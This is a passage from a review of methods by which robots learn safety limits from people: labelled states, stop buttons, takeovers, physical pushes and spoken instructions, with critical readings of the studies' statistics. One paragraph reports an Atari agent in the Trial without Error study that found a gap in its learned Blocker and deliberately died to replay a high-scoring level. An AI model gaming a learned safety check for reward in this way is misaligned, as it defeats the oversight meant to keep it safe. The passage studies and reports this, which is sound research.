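The researchers then compared SECURE with AIRL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. In the first test, a car had to cross an area where 16 other cars were moving at random, and a program supplied the demonstrations. SECURE reached the goal in 49.2% of runs and AIRL in 46.8%, but dangerous situations occurred in 4.2% of runs with SECURE and 75.4% with AIRL. In the second test, they used a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to push a top-heavy block. SECURE succeeded in 96.6% of runs and never toppled the block,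 while AIRL succeeded in 52.9% and toppled it in 31.3%.

When the shield picked a safe action at random instead of averaging, the rate of dangerous runs in the car test rose by 18 percentage points. Without the wider search for safe actions, it rose by 68 points.

The researchers also taught a real robot arm to cut tofu with a knife, guiding it by hand and using their own arms to provide 450 near-dangerous states. In ten runs, SECURE completed the task nine times and never touched a person's arm. AIRL completed it eight times and made contact in all ten runs, as did a method that copied the demonstrations. The safety result is striking, but ten runs without contact are statistically compatible with a true contact rate of up to about 26%, and the improvement in task completion is only one run.

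In all these tests, only SECURE received near-dangerous examples. The comparison shows that such examples are very useful when combined with a shield, but other methods might also have become much safer with them.

### Can half the labels be wrong?

According to the paper, SECURE performs strongly even when up to 50% of the labels are wrong. This cannot be literally true at 50% if the errors are random, because safe and unsafe states would then be equally likely to be labelled "unsafe". The labels would contain no information about safety, so no algorithm could learn a limit from them.

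For each task, the supplement gives the success rate, followed by the rate of collisions or falls.

| Labels flipped | Car | Block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3%, 3.3% | 99.3%, 0.0% |
| 10% | 44.0%, 8.3% | 77.6%, 17.0% |
| 25% | 48.3%, 4.0% | 32.0%, 1.7% |
| 50% | 42.7%, 5.3% | 64.7%, 3.0% |

Performance does not decline steadily as the labels get worse. The block fell far more often with 10% of the labels wrong than with 50%, and the success rate was lowest at 25%. At 50%, the success rate had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so training sometimes worked and sometimes failed almost completely. Describing the block results as "robust" therefore overstates how reliable the training was.

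The low collision rate in the car test is harder to explain. The network trained on 50% wrong labels must have blocked some dangerous actions, because a shield that never intervenes does not lower the collision rate. In a different test, the researchers provided only one unsafe example for every four safe ones, and the network learned to classify every state as safe. The collision rate was then 73.7%, about the same as with no shield. The supplement does not describe how the researchers chose which labels to flip. If they flipped mostly safe labels, for example, the remaining labels would still have been informative. Alternatively, a shield might make the car safer even if it blocks actions more or less arbitrarily. A test with a random barrier function could distinguish these explanations.

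Until someone runs such a test, the result gives no reason to think SECURE can tolerate users who are wrong half the time. The test with too few unsafe examples is probably more relevant to a home, where safe examples will be much easier for people to provide than near-dangerous ones.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

The user study is closer to the coffee robot's situation. Yang and colleagues recruited 12 people who were not roboticists, ten men and two women, most of them under 36. Each person guided a robot arm by hand five times to show it how to set down a cup. The robot then replayed the motion, pausing at four points. At each pause, the person moved their own arm around the robot to show safe and unsafe positions, and tilted the gripper to show safe and unsafe angles for the cup. This took less than an hour and produced 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person.

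In a second session, the participants fetched a book and turned to certain pages while the robot served the coffee beside them. The policy and the barrier function each came from either the participant's own data or everyone's pooled data. Each participant experienced all four combinations three times and rated every run. The table gives the average ratings.

| Policy learned from | Barrier learned from | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
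|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Pooled data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Pooled data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

A pooled policy combined with a personal barrier was rated highest on all three scales. Yang and colleagues suggest that a policy may benefit from more demonstrations, while a barrier may benefit from being personal. The safety ratings fit the first idea, as they were higher with the pooled policy whichever barrier the robot used. The second idea has less support, because the personal barrier was rated lower than the pooled one on every scale when the policy came from a person's own data. Averaged over both policies, the personal barrier's safety rating was 33.4, against 34.3 for the pooled barrier. No differences between the four combinations were statistically significant, and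 the standard errors of the safety ratings were between 2.2 and 3.3 points.

The participants' comments favour the personal barrier more clearly. One said it was "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". With the pooled barrier, one person felt the robot was aiming the cup at their face, while another found the robot too cautious because it avoided their arm even from far away. One would expect both complaints if the pooled barrier were too loose for some people and too strict for others, but these are remarks from only a few participants.

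The study shows that people without training in robotics can provide the examples SECURE needs in under an hour, and that they rate the resulting robot fairly highly while working next to it. But every run used SECURE, so the ratings cannot show whether the shield made people safer or made them feel safer. Participants might have given a slow, well-behaved arm similar ratings without the shield.

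## Learning from stops, takeovers and physical corrections

In the coffee study, people marked unsafe positions before the robot served them. In everyday use they are more likely to react while it is moving, by pressing a stop button, taking over the controls or pushing the arm aside. An interruption takes little effort and comes at about the moment something is going wrong, but it is hard to interpret. If someone stops the arm 30 centimetres from their hand, they probably expected trouble within a second or two, so the place where the arm stopped may be safe. The robot also can't tell whether they feared for their hand, the laptop beside it or the coffee.

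### A stop as a forecast

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, treat a stop as evidence of what the person expects to happen next. In their model, the probability that someone stops the robot in state s is

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ])

The expression in square brackets is the discounted cost from s onwards if the robot continues to follow its policy, or the policy the person believes, perhaps wrongly, that it has. The parameter α measures how readily the person reacts to a given expected cost. The discount factor γ describes how far ahead the person looks and can differ from the one the robot uses for planning.

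Suppose a hazard with a cost of 1 lies ten steps ahead and α is 1. For a far-sighted person with a γ of 0.98, the expected cost is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, and the probability that they stop the robot at that step is 0.56. For a short-sighted person with a γ of 0.7, the probability is only 0.03. If the short-sighted person decides afresh at every step, they will still stop the robot before the hazard about 90% of the time, but in more than half of those cases the robot will be within four steps of the hazard.

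Unlike comparisons, stops let the robot learn where zero cost is, because adding a constant to every cost makes stops more likely. The scale stays unknown because the formula depends only on α multiplied by the cost, so a jumpy person facing a small danger can stop the robot as often as a calm person facing a large one. The scale matters because Poletti and colleagues subtract the learned cost from the reward instead of setting a threshold. If the robot assumes the same α for everyone, it will apply heavier penalties for jumpy users.

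The robot infers the cost by describing each state and action with a list of features and estimating the weight of each feature. It uses Bayesian inference, starting with a range of plausible weights and giving more probability to those that make the observed stops and the runs without stops more likely. It searches the possible weights with a random method like the one Papadimitriou and Brown used for ranked demonstrations.

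A small example shows how this can reveal why a person stopped the robot. The robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the hand being a hazard and, independently, 50% to the laptop being one. Each hazard would carry a penalty of 1. The far-sighted person stops the arm when both objects are ten steps ahead, which raises both probabilities to 71%. The arm then approaches only the laptop, and the person does not stop it at the same distance. The probability for the laptop falls to 52%, while the probability for the hand rises to 79%. After a second approach to the laptop without a stop, the probabilities are 32% for the laptop and 87% for the hand.

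### When nobody presses the button

In this example, the robot learned from the quiet approaches which object the person was worried about. It would have learned almost nothing from the short-sighted person's silence, because at ten steps' distance that person stays silent 97% of the time even if the laptop is a hazard. Inattention also makes silence less informative. If the far-sighted person looks at the robot only half the time, the probability that they stay silent despite a hazard rises from 44% to 72%. The formula does not account for people who look away or leave the room, so a robot that uses it will treat their silence as approval and miss dangers.

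It also makes no allowance for accidental stops. If no cost lies ahead, the probability of a stop is exactly 0, so the robot must attribute every press of the button to some hazard. Just as one careless run across the rug was enough to rule out a hard limit when the robot learned from demonstrations, one careless press is enough to make it infer a cost, although many later runs without a stop can make that cost small.

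Poletti and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where a simple robot had to reach a goal among five fixed hazards. A program stopped the robot according to the formula, with an α of 1 and a γ of 0.8. After 100 rounds with ten pieces of feedback each, the robot earned about five times as much reward as the best of three robots trained without feedback. One of those three had trained for 5,500 rounds. This shows that stops can carry enough information to learn from. But the program produced its stops with the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, which made learning much easier than it would be from people.

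The researchers therefore also surveyed 100 volunteers. Each watched nine videos of a simulated robot that hit at most one hazard per video, and said whether and when they would have stopped it. The researchers kept α at 1 and used four values of γ between 0.7 and 0.98 to calculate when the formula would stop the robot. They plotted the results for four videos. In three, the median human stopping time was close to at least one of the four predictions. In the second video it was not close to any of them, and the researchers do not explain why.

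The fit is limited evidence, because a different γ may match in each video. A stricter test would estimate a person's γ from some videos and use it to predict their stops in others. The volunteers also watched recordings in which nobody could get hurt, and they might stop a real arm earlier if it were carrying hot coffee towards them.

### Watching every action

A lack of intervention is good evidence that an action was acceptable only if somebody is definitely watching. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) ensured this by having a person watch every frame while a program learned to play three Atari video games. Whenever an action was about to cause a catastrophe, such as losing a life, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the program received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a classifier called the Blocker, which had learned to imitate the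 person's decisions, took over and guarded the program for the rest of its training.

Two of the researchers watched the agent play, so the feedback did not come from non-experts. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, and set the Blocker to miss as few dangers as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, none occurred. In Road Runner, deaths on the first level fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

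An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in Road Runner. After 16 million frames, the program began to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for its pursuer, because dying at the right moment let it repeat a level on which it scored well. The Blocker had probably seen too few examples of this to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. A learning robot can thus find gaps in a learned limit simply because they allow more reward.

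The labour was a larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time a person needs as

time per frame × frames per dangerous frame × dangerous frames needed

The safer a robot already is, the longer someone has to watch it to collect examples of danger. In Pong, collecting 120 examples took about four and a half hours, with one frame in 166 dangerous and 0.8 seconds of the person's time spent on each frame. Once the program had learned to avoid the danger, only about one frame in 100,000 was dangerous, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimated time was at least a year.

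The Blocker was also still needed after the program had mastered Pong, because the probability that the program would choose a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. When they used penalties without blocking, the program kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, apparently because it had to experience them again to relearn how bad they were.

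### Why people take over

The person in these experiments saw each action before the program carried it out. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that this is unrealistic for a robot, which can't check every movement with its user. The user has to decide on the basis of what they expect the robot to do next. In their model, people take over when their own action would be enough of an improvement to justify the effort:

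P(takeover) = Φ(Q_person − Q_robot − k)

Here Q_person is the long-run value of the action the person would take, Q_robot is the value they expect from the robot's action, and k is the effort of taking over. The cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the result into a probability, which is one half when the input is 0 and close to 1 when the input is large.

Korkmaz and Bıyık use the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Suppose taking over is better by 3 if the jar is glass and by 0.5 if it is plastic. If taking over requires an effort of 1, the person does so 98% of the time for the glass jar and 31% for the plastic one. If they first have to get out of a chair, and the effort rises to 3, they take over only half the time for the glass jar. A robot that still assumes an effort of 1 will treat the times they don't take over as approval. For someone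 with limited mobility, this error could affect almost every delivery.

MILE uses the formula to train a policy directly, with no separate cost. It learns from both takeovers and silence, on the assumption that silence means the robot's action was good enough. In a study on a real arm, ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised the robot as it fitted a block through a matching hole. They took over about 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that they would not intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, whereas people may wait for the robot to fail in some recoverable way before stepping in.

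Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that timing does depend on what happened earlier. Eight people supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not they took over at that moment. What distinguished the takeovers was a lack of progress over the preceding steps. If V*(s) is again the best expected total reward from state s, people tended to take over when

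V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

that is, when the robot's prospects had improved by less than δ over the last k steps.

The researchers built a simulated supervisor on this rule and used it to compare six learning methods. Its ranking of the methods matched the ranking from tests with real people, while that of a simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions did not. Six methods are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason for caution about the many studies that rely on simulated takeovers. For instance, the simulated people in MILE's own tests took over according to MILE's formula.

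The finding creates a problem for safety. Suppose the coffee robot correctly waits for someone to move their hand, but another person across the room thinks it is stuck, takes the controls and moves it on. A robot that treats every takeover as a sign of danger will learn that waiting is unsafe. This false alarm could lead it to keep moving when a hand is in the way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes protective withdrawals from takeovers that rescue a stalled task, and calls for records that show which occurred. A simple way to record this would be to give the user a separate button for each.

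People may behave differently when a robot could hurt someone, though. The study's tasks involved picking up and assembling objects in a simulation, where a bad action could waste time but not injure anyone.

### Late reactions and bad rescues

At ten actions per second, a person who takes half a second to react is five steps late. A robot can allow for this delay if it knows the person's habits, but a wrong assumption can mislead it. Suppose someone starts watching the arm ten steps before a hazard and stops it only two steps before. Using Poletti and colleagues' formula with an α of 1, a robot that assumes a γ of 0.7 estimates the hazard's cost at about 0.77. If it assumes a γ of 0.98, its estimate is only 0.13, about six times smaller, because such a far-sighted person would hardly have let the arm continue for eight steps towards a serious hazard. The robot may then miss the danger.

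People may also perform badly once they have control, and a robot that copies every correction will learn their clumsy actions too. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's actions during takeovers were worse than those in their demonstrations. The final policy often chose different actions in the same states, perhaps because it had learned another way to do the task, such as grasping an object from the other side.

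To avoid this, the robot can learn only from the fact that the person stepped in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward at the start of each takeover and does not assume that the person's actions are nearly optimal. RLIF still depends on timing, since if the person takes over late, the penalty falls on a state reached some time after the mistake. Training can pass the penalty back to earlier actions, but this takes many runs.

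Teegavarapu and colleagues developed Q-OIL, which uses the person's actions as suggestions. It gives the robot a small bonus for those actions, so that the robot explores in the same direction but can still settle on better ones. A simple bonus would lead the robot to value the mistakes that made the person step in, because reinforcement learning credits earlier actions for later rewards. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping separate estimates of long-run value with and without the bonus, and passing only the latter back to earlier steps.

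In a test with four people and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL succeeded more often than five alternatives, and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. On a real arm supervised by one person, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the alternatives', and it required almost 30% less human effort. These figures measure task success, so they don't show that the robot was safer.

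Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, come closer to learning a limit. Their system, WHIRL, controls a robot hand with 16 joints, and an operator takes over by pressing a foot pedal. WHIRL learns to predict the probability that the operator will press the pedal at the next step, and training steers the policy away from actions that make a press likely. The prediction affects the choice of actions but not the estimate of long-run reward. Yin and colleagues separated them because takeovers reflect the operator's habits as well as real danger, and they did not want those habits to distort the estimated value of what leads up to a takeover.

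One operator supervised all the training and followed a fixed rule of taking over only if the hand was about to leave its workspace or drop the object. This avoids impatient takeovers, but an ordinary user would have to be very disciplined to do the same. In a task of picking up an object and placing it on a target, WHIRL succeeded in 27 of 30 runs without help, compared with 18 of 30 for a similar method that learned from takeovers without predicting them. In a drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps near the end of training, compared with 11.3% for the other method.

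*Physical AI* points out that fewer takeovers don't indicate progress if failures increase, and a user may simply have given up. With WHIRL, success rose as takeovers fell, so this explanation doesn't apply. But each method was trained only once per task, and the operator knew which method was running. Yin and colleagues also warn that the system learns one operator's level of caution and may need recalibrating for another.

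### What a push rules out

A push on the arm contains more information than a stop because it has a direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use that direction to learn a limit while the robot is working. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC), in which it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. It chooses the plan ξ with the lowest value of

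B(ξ) = J(ξ) − w ln(−g(ξ))

J measures how badly the plan does at the task. The learned limit g is negative for safe plans and reaches 0 at the boundary, and w is a small positive weight. The second term keeps the robot away from the boundary by growing as g approaches 0, from 0 at g = −1 to 2.3w at g = −0.1 and 4.6w at g = −0.01.

The person's limit is unknown, but the method assumes that a push improves the plan as judged by that limit. This means the push must point within 90 degrees of the direction that lowers B fastest. Half of all directions satisfy this condition, so the person needn't be precise. The strength of the push doesn't matter, which helps because people nervous of a robot may push too gently and others may push too hard.

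Suppose the only unknown is how far the cup must stay from a hand, somewhere between 0 and 60 centimetres. The robot tries 30. If the person pushes the arm away from the hand, the robot rules out everything below 30 and tries 45. If they then push it back towards the hand, it rules out everything above 45.

Real limits usually depend on several quantities, so Xie and colleagues write g as a weighted sum of features such as position and tilt. The possible weights start as a box with one dimension for each weight. Each push cuts the box along a flat surface through the robot's current guess, and the robot discards the weights on one side. It also discards any weights that would already make the current plan unsafe, because Xie and colleagues assume that people push before the robot crosses their limit.

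Because the cut passes through the current guess, a guess near a corner might remove only a sliver. The robot therefore picks the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits into the remaining space. Xie and colleagues prove that, with r weights, each push then removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. If the weights that would satisfy the person include a ball of volume V_ball, and the box has volume V_box, the robot finds acceptable weights within

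K = ln(V_ball / V_box) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. The reasoning is that valid pushes never remove any of the ball, so the remaining space can't become smaller than it.

In a simulated pendulum task with two unknown weights, the formula gives a maximum of 16 corrections. (The paper gives 17.28, which appears to leave out a factor of π.) A program that had access to the true limit needed 11.8 corrections on average. It needed about 240 with a method that also used the strength of each correction. For a simulated arm with five weights, the formula gives a maximum of 69, and the program needed 25 to 30.

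The guarantee fails if the right weights lie outside the initial box. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining space then shrinks towards the edge of the box, so the robot reports that the box was probably wrong if its last guess is very close to an edge. In a simulated test with a box that was too small, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections with its guess near the edge. This edge check may not work so well if a feature is missing altogether. If the robot's model includes only distance, corrections from a user who cares about tilt might seem contradictory, and the robot's guesses could then get stuck in the middle of the box.

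### Fifteen people and a watering pot

Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 students at Arizona State University, 13 men and two women, most of whom had never operated a robot. The students played two computer games, using a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. Each student made ten attempts at each game, with up to 25 corrections per attempt. The success rate was 89.3% in both games, and successful attempts took an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm.

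The same students then taught a real arm to pour water from a watering pot into a sink as it moved past. They corrected it by pushing the arm. The nozzle stayed sealed until they were satisfied. Over five attempts each, 84% succeeded, with an average of 6.9 corrections. This is far less feedback than the thousands of labelled runs that methods such as RLSF needed in simulation. However, an attempt counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water went into the sink, which does not directly measure how much the robot spilled.

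Most failures in the studies came from wrong corrections. One student told the drone to go up when it should have gone down, and could not fix the mistake afterwards. The algorithm never restores weights it has discarded, so a single wrong correction can permanently remove the correct limit. Xie and colleagues suggest discarding weights less strictly after each correction or filtering out doubtful corrections first, but they tested neither idea.

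The learned limit was also incomplete. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and it learned little about the bottom edge. It would probably crash if given a target below the gate. Demonstrations have the same weakness, since they also mainly reveal the limits that get in the way of the task.

### Learning from people who push too hard

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues assume that people will make mistakes when they push the robot to correct it. Their robot learns the weights of a reward, such as how much to avoid carrying a cup over a pitcher, so it learns a preference that other rewards can outweigh, not a limit. But mistaken pushes are a problem for any robot that adjusts its estimate after each push.

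Suppose the correct weight for passing over the pitcher is −1 and the robot's current estimate is 0. Any change that leaves the estimate between 0 and −2 brings it closer to the correct value. If the person pushes too hard and the estimate jumps to −2.5, it is further away than before. The person then has to push the other way, and the robot may swing back and forth without ever settling. In general, an update helps only if

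‖θ* − θ_new‖ < ‖θ* − θ_old‖

where θ* is the list of correct weights. StROL adjusts the learning rule so that as many different pushes as possible satisfy this condition.

Before the robot meets any users, a program simulates people with various preferences who push with random errors, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the ordinary update. The designer has to guess which preferences are common and how people err. If most people either want the cup kept away from the pitcher or don't care, the network learns to move the estimate of a user's preference towards one of those two, even when the push is clumsy.

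In simulations with a robot arm, StROL did better than the existing methods even when the simulated people made much larger errors than it had trained on. When their preferences differed from the designer's guess, it did about as well as the others. In a driving simulation, its advantage disappeared in both cases.

Mehta and colleagues also recruited 12 people from the Virginia Tech community (average age 23.5), who pushed a real robot arm to teach it three ways of carrying a cup around a plate and a pitcher. Averaged over the three tasks, participants spent less time correcting the arm with StROL than with two existing methods, and its motion was closer to the ideal. They also found StROL more intuitive. The designer's guess had covered only two of the three tasks, so the method could cope with some gaps in that guess. But the robot showed participants the ideal motion before each task,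 so the study tested whether they could convey a given preference, not whether they could work out their own.

A strong correction from the network helps people with common preferences but disadvantages those with unusual ones. Someone who wants the cup to pass behind them because they can see only on one side might push the arm correctly every time, yet it could still drift back towards what most people want. Mehta and colleagues keep the correction no larger than the original update, and recommend giving it less weight when the designer has no reliable information about the users.

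## Learning from stated reasons and spoken instructions

Someone who can see only on one side may have to push a robot arm away from their blind side at every delivery. Saying "I can't see on my left" once would explain all the pushes and also apply to objects the robot has never carried. But the robot has to work out what the words refer to and how strictly the speaker means them.

### What a reason adds to a verdict

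Suppose a person rejects a delivery in which the robot's arm moved fast, came near their hand and tilted the cup. If only one of these was the cause and the robot considers all three equally likely, the label "unsafe" leaves each at 33%. The robot could find the cause by changing one thing at a time, but some of those deliveries would be unsafe too. If the person says "too close" and is right, the robot can rule out the other two causes at once.

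Now suppose the person names the true cause 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. After they say "too close", the probability that distance was the cause is

P(distance | "too close") = (⅓ × 0.8) / (⅓ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.1) = 0.8

The probabilities for speed and tilt fall to 10% each. If the fault recurs in another delivery and the person gives the same reason, the probability for distance rises to 0.64/0.66, or 97%. This assumes that the person's errors are independent, which they are not if the person always blames distance when speed is what frightens them.

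Causes can also interact, as distance and speed do. At 1 metre per second, the arm from the earlier examples is too close at 15 centimetres. At half that speed it can stop in about 6 centimetres, so the same distance is safe. The reason "too close" was true of the rejected delivery, but a robot that learned a fixed minimum distance from it would raise false alarms when moving slowly.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, replaced the fixed 80% with a formula. Their program shows a person two drives by a simulated car, asks which they prefer, and then asks which feature was most responsible. The probability that the person names feature f is

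P(f) = exp(β w_f Δ_f) / Σ exp(β wᵢ Δᵢ)

where Δ_f is the size of the difference between the drives in that feature, w_f is its importance to the person, and the sum runs over all the features. People are therefore most reliable when one difference dominates. With β = 1 and three features, a person names distance 91% of the time if it contributes 3 and the others contribute nothing. If speed contributes 2, this falls to 71%.

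With simulated feedback, the program learned the true reward faster from comparisons with reasons than from comparisons alone, even when the simulated users made mistakes. In a pilot with a few people, the estimated β for their comparisons was 5.65 when they gave reasons and 1.6 when they did not. Thinking about the reason may have made them more careful, but the version that asked for reasons also chose pairs that differed in fewer features, and such pairs are easier to compare. In a later lab study, people preferred the driving the car had learned with reasons.

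### Justifications in a driving game

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used reasons to mark which preferences concern safety. Their task was a computer game in which a car should cover as much of a winding track as possible and keep off the grass. To avoid accidents during training, they first trained a neural network on recordings of 600 drives to act as a simulator, called a world model. A person then drove in this simulator for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose.

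The system cut these drives into 20-step clips and showed them to the person in random pairs. The person said whether each clip was safe. If both were safe, the system asked which was better, and the person could answer "equally". The person could also skip unclear pairs. The justification was therefore an answer to a fixed question, and the person could not add an explanation.

It enters training through the label μ. If p is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that the person prefers the first clip, training reduces the loss

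L = −[μ ln p + (1 − μ) ln(1 − p)]

The label μ is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first, and 0.5 if the clips are equally good or both unsafe. If only the second clip is safe, the label is 0, and if both are safe and the person prefers the second, it is 0.25. The loss is lowest when p equals μ. For a label of 0.75, this happens when the first clip's total reward exceeds the second's by ln 3, or about 1.1. For a label of 1, no difference is large enough, so training keeps increasing it.

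Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that the learned reward will prioritise safety. They argue that while p is still near 0.5, a safety answer changes the model more than an ordinary preference does (twice as much with these labels). This is a reason to expect safer driving, but the method has no separate cost or threshold to limit how often the car may leave the road.

After 500 pairs, the car trained with justifications spent significantly less time on the grass in ten test drives than cars trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and covered less track. The person took about 7.9 seconds per pair, compared with 7.1 to 7.4 seconds without justifications. Even without justifications, the labelling rules required the person to prefer a clip on the road to one on the grass. The justification only gave that preference more weight than a preference for faster driving, so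 the gain did not come from ruling out explanations, as it did in the example of the cup.

The feedback came from only two people, and Kazantzidis and colleagues describe neither as a non-expert. One was the main labeller, and the other independently labelled the same 600 pairs. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that contained an unsafe clip and on 23% of the rest. The car trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass but drove nearer the edge, probably because that person had accepted more borderline clips as safe.

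The researchers also deliberately corrupted some answers. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car trained with justifications still stayed almost entirely on the road, while the others got much worse. Errors about unsafe clips did far more damage. The method was somewhat resistant to them up to an error rate of 10%, but failed above 15%.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the person named the most serious hazard in each pair. When only potholes were added, lowering the pothole label from 1 to 0.95 kept the car off the grass almost completely but made it hit more potholes. Lowering the grass label did the reverse. With all three hazards, however, giving safety answers more weight than ordinary preferences no longer helped overall. The car hit fewer other cars but hit more potholes and spent more time on the grass.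 Ordinary preferences seem to have carried safety information too, because the labellers marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle it had not yet hit.

### Is it the reason that helps?

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives by human annotators, who also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The network that scores the drives must also predict these reasons, which should steer it towards the features people care about. The researchers compared this with adding a penalty on learned rewards that are large or change abruptly. Three annotators then chose between drives without knowing how the vehicle had been trained.

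| Reward learned from | Clearance from obstacles | Successful drives | Annotators' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and penalty | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons beat preferences alone on every measure here, but the penalty did even better and required no extra answers. A study that compares reasons only with plain preferences may therefore credit reasons with gains that better training would also have produced. When the learned reward had half as much influence on the vehicle, combining all three gave the highest success rate, 78.3%.

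### From ordinary speech to rules

A list of reasons limits what people can say. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people explain a preference in their own words and used a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to translate the explanation. In one example, a person watching a simulated robot in a corridor preferred one clip because the robot moved more slowly and didn't come as close to hitting a human or a wall. The language model returned two entries, a large distance to humans and a low speed, both marked as good. The system then finds the moments in the clip when the distance was greatest and the speed was lowest. Training raises the reward for those moments if the person praised the feature and lowers it if they criticised it.

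This eases the credit assignment problem, because the robot no longer has to apply one verdict to the whole clip. But the information about the wall was lost, because the designers' list of features contained only the distance to the goal, the distance to humans and the speed.

Spoken feedback doesn't require a comparison. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2025) reports that robots learned almost twice as fast from remarks as from comparisons, since people had to watch only one run. What people choose to talk about is also informative. For example, someone who asks for larger slices of cake and doesn't mention the syrup is probably content with it. These results concern preferences in general, though, and it would be riskier to assume that someone who doesn't mention a hazard is content with it.

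For people who cannot push a robot's arm or hold a joystick, speech may be one of the few practical ways to correct it. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) recruited ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, seven women and three men with an average age of 45. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot bringing a user things from a kitchen, then said or typed what they thought of it. Their responses ranged from 4 to 226 words.

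A language model processes these remarks one phase of the task at a time. It first sorts them into categories used by occupational therapists, which separate, for example, a physical limitation from a need to feel safe. It then writes a default setting, any exceptions, and a reason for each. If someone dislikes having the robot on their left, the rule might be to keep a medium distance in general and a large one on that side. Finally, the model converts the rules into yes-or-no decision trees for speed, distance and how often the robot announces what it is doing. It produces ten versions, and a second language model picks the one with the fewest structural faults, such as a question without a "no" branch. The second model does not check whether the rules match what the person meant.

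Two experts compared the trees with the 42 preferences the model had inferred and found that the trees preserved all 42. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what people had said, and most participants agreed that the settings suited them. In early trials without the sorting step, the model made severe logical errors, although Shankar and colleagues did not test this formally. The robot has not yet run any of the rules, so participants judged only a description of its behaviour.

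### Adding a limit while the robot moves

Some hazards, such as a fresh coffee spill, appear only while the robot is working. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let a person name something for the robot to avoid at any moment. A vision-language model, which matches words to parts of an image, draws a box around it. The robot uses its depth camera to project the box onto the floor and treats that area as forbidden. It then calculates the larger set of states from which it could no longer avoid the area, and a safety filter overrides the planner when the robot is about to enter that set.

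The researchers tested the system in two simulated rooms, where the robot had to avoid a rug or an exercise area, and with a real robot that had to stay out of an area marked with caution tape. Only the full system avoided both the newly forbidden area and the physical obstacles. Versions without the language model ignored the forbidden area, and versions without the filter failed to avoid one or the other. Going round the tape lengthened the real robot's trip from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds. The researchers chose the commands themselves, so the tests don't show how well the system would understand ordinary users.

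The timing of a command also matters. In one simulation the robot needed three seconds to update its limits, enough time to travel 3 metres at its top speed of 1 metre per second. When the command came 12 seconds into the run, the robot could no longer avoid the exercise area and could only leave it as fast as possible. A user would still need a stop button for emergencies.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes the safety limit as written input, so a change in requirements doesn't call for a new filter. The filter reduced violations in tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, but it generalised only partly to limits it hadn't been trained on.

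*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) extended the approach to speed. Its language model fills in a form with the type of limit, the object, a minimum distance and maximum speeds. In 90% of simulated runs with instructions such as "move slowly near the sofa", the robot reached its goal without breaking any limit.

### What gets lost between the words and the limit

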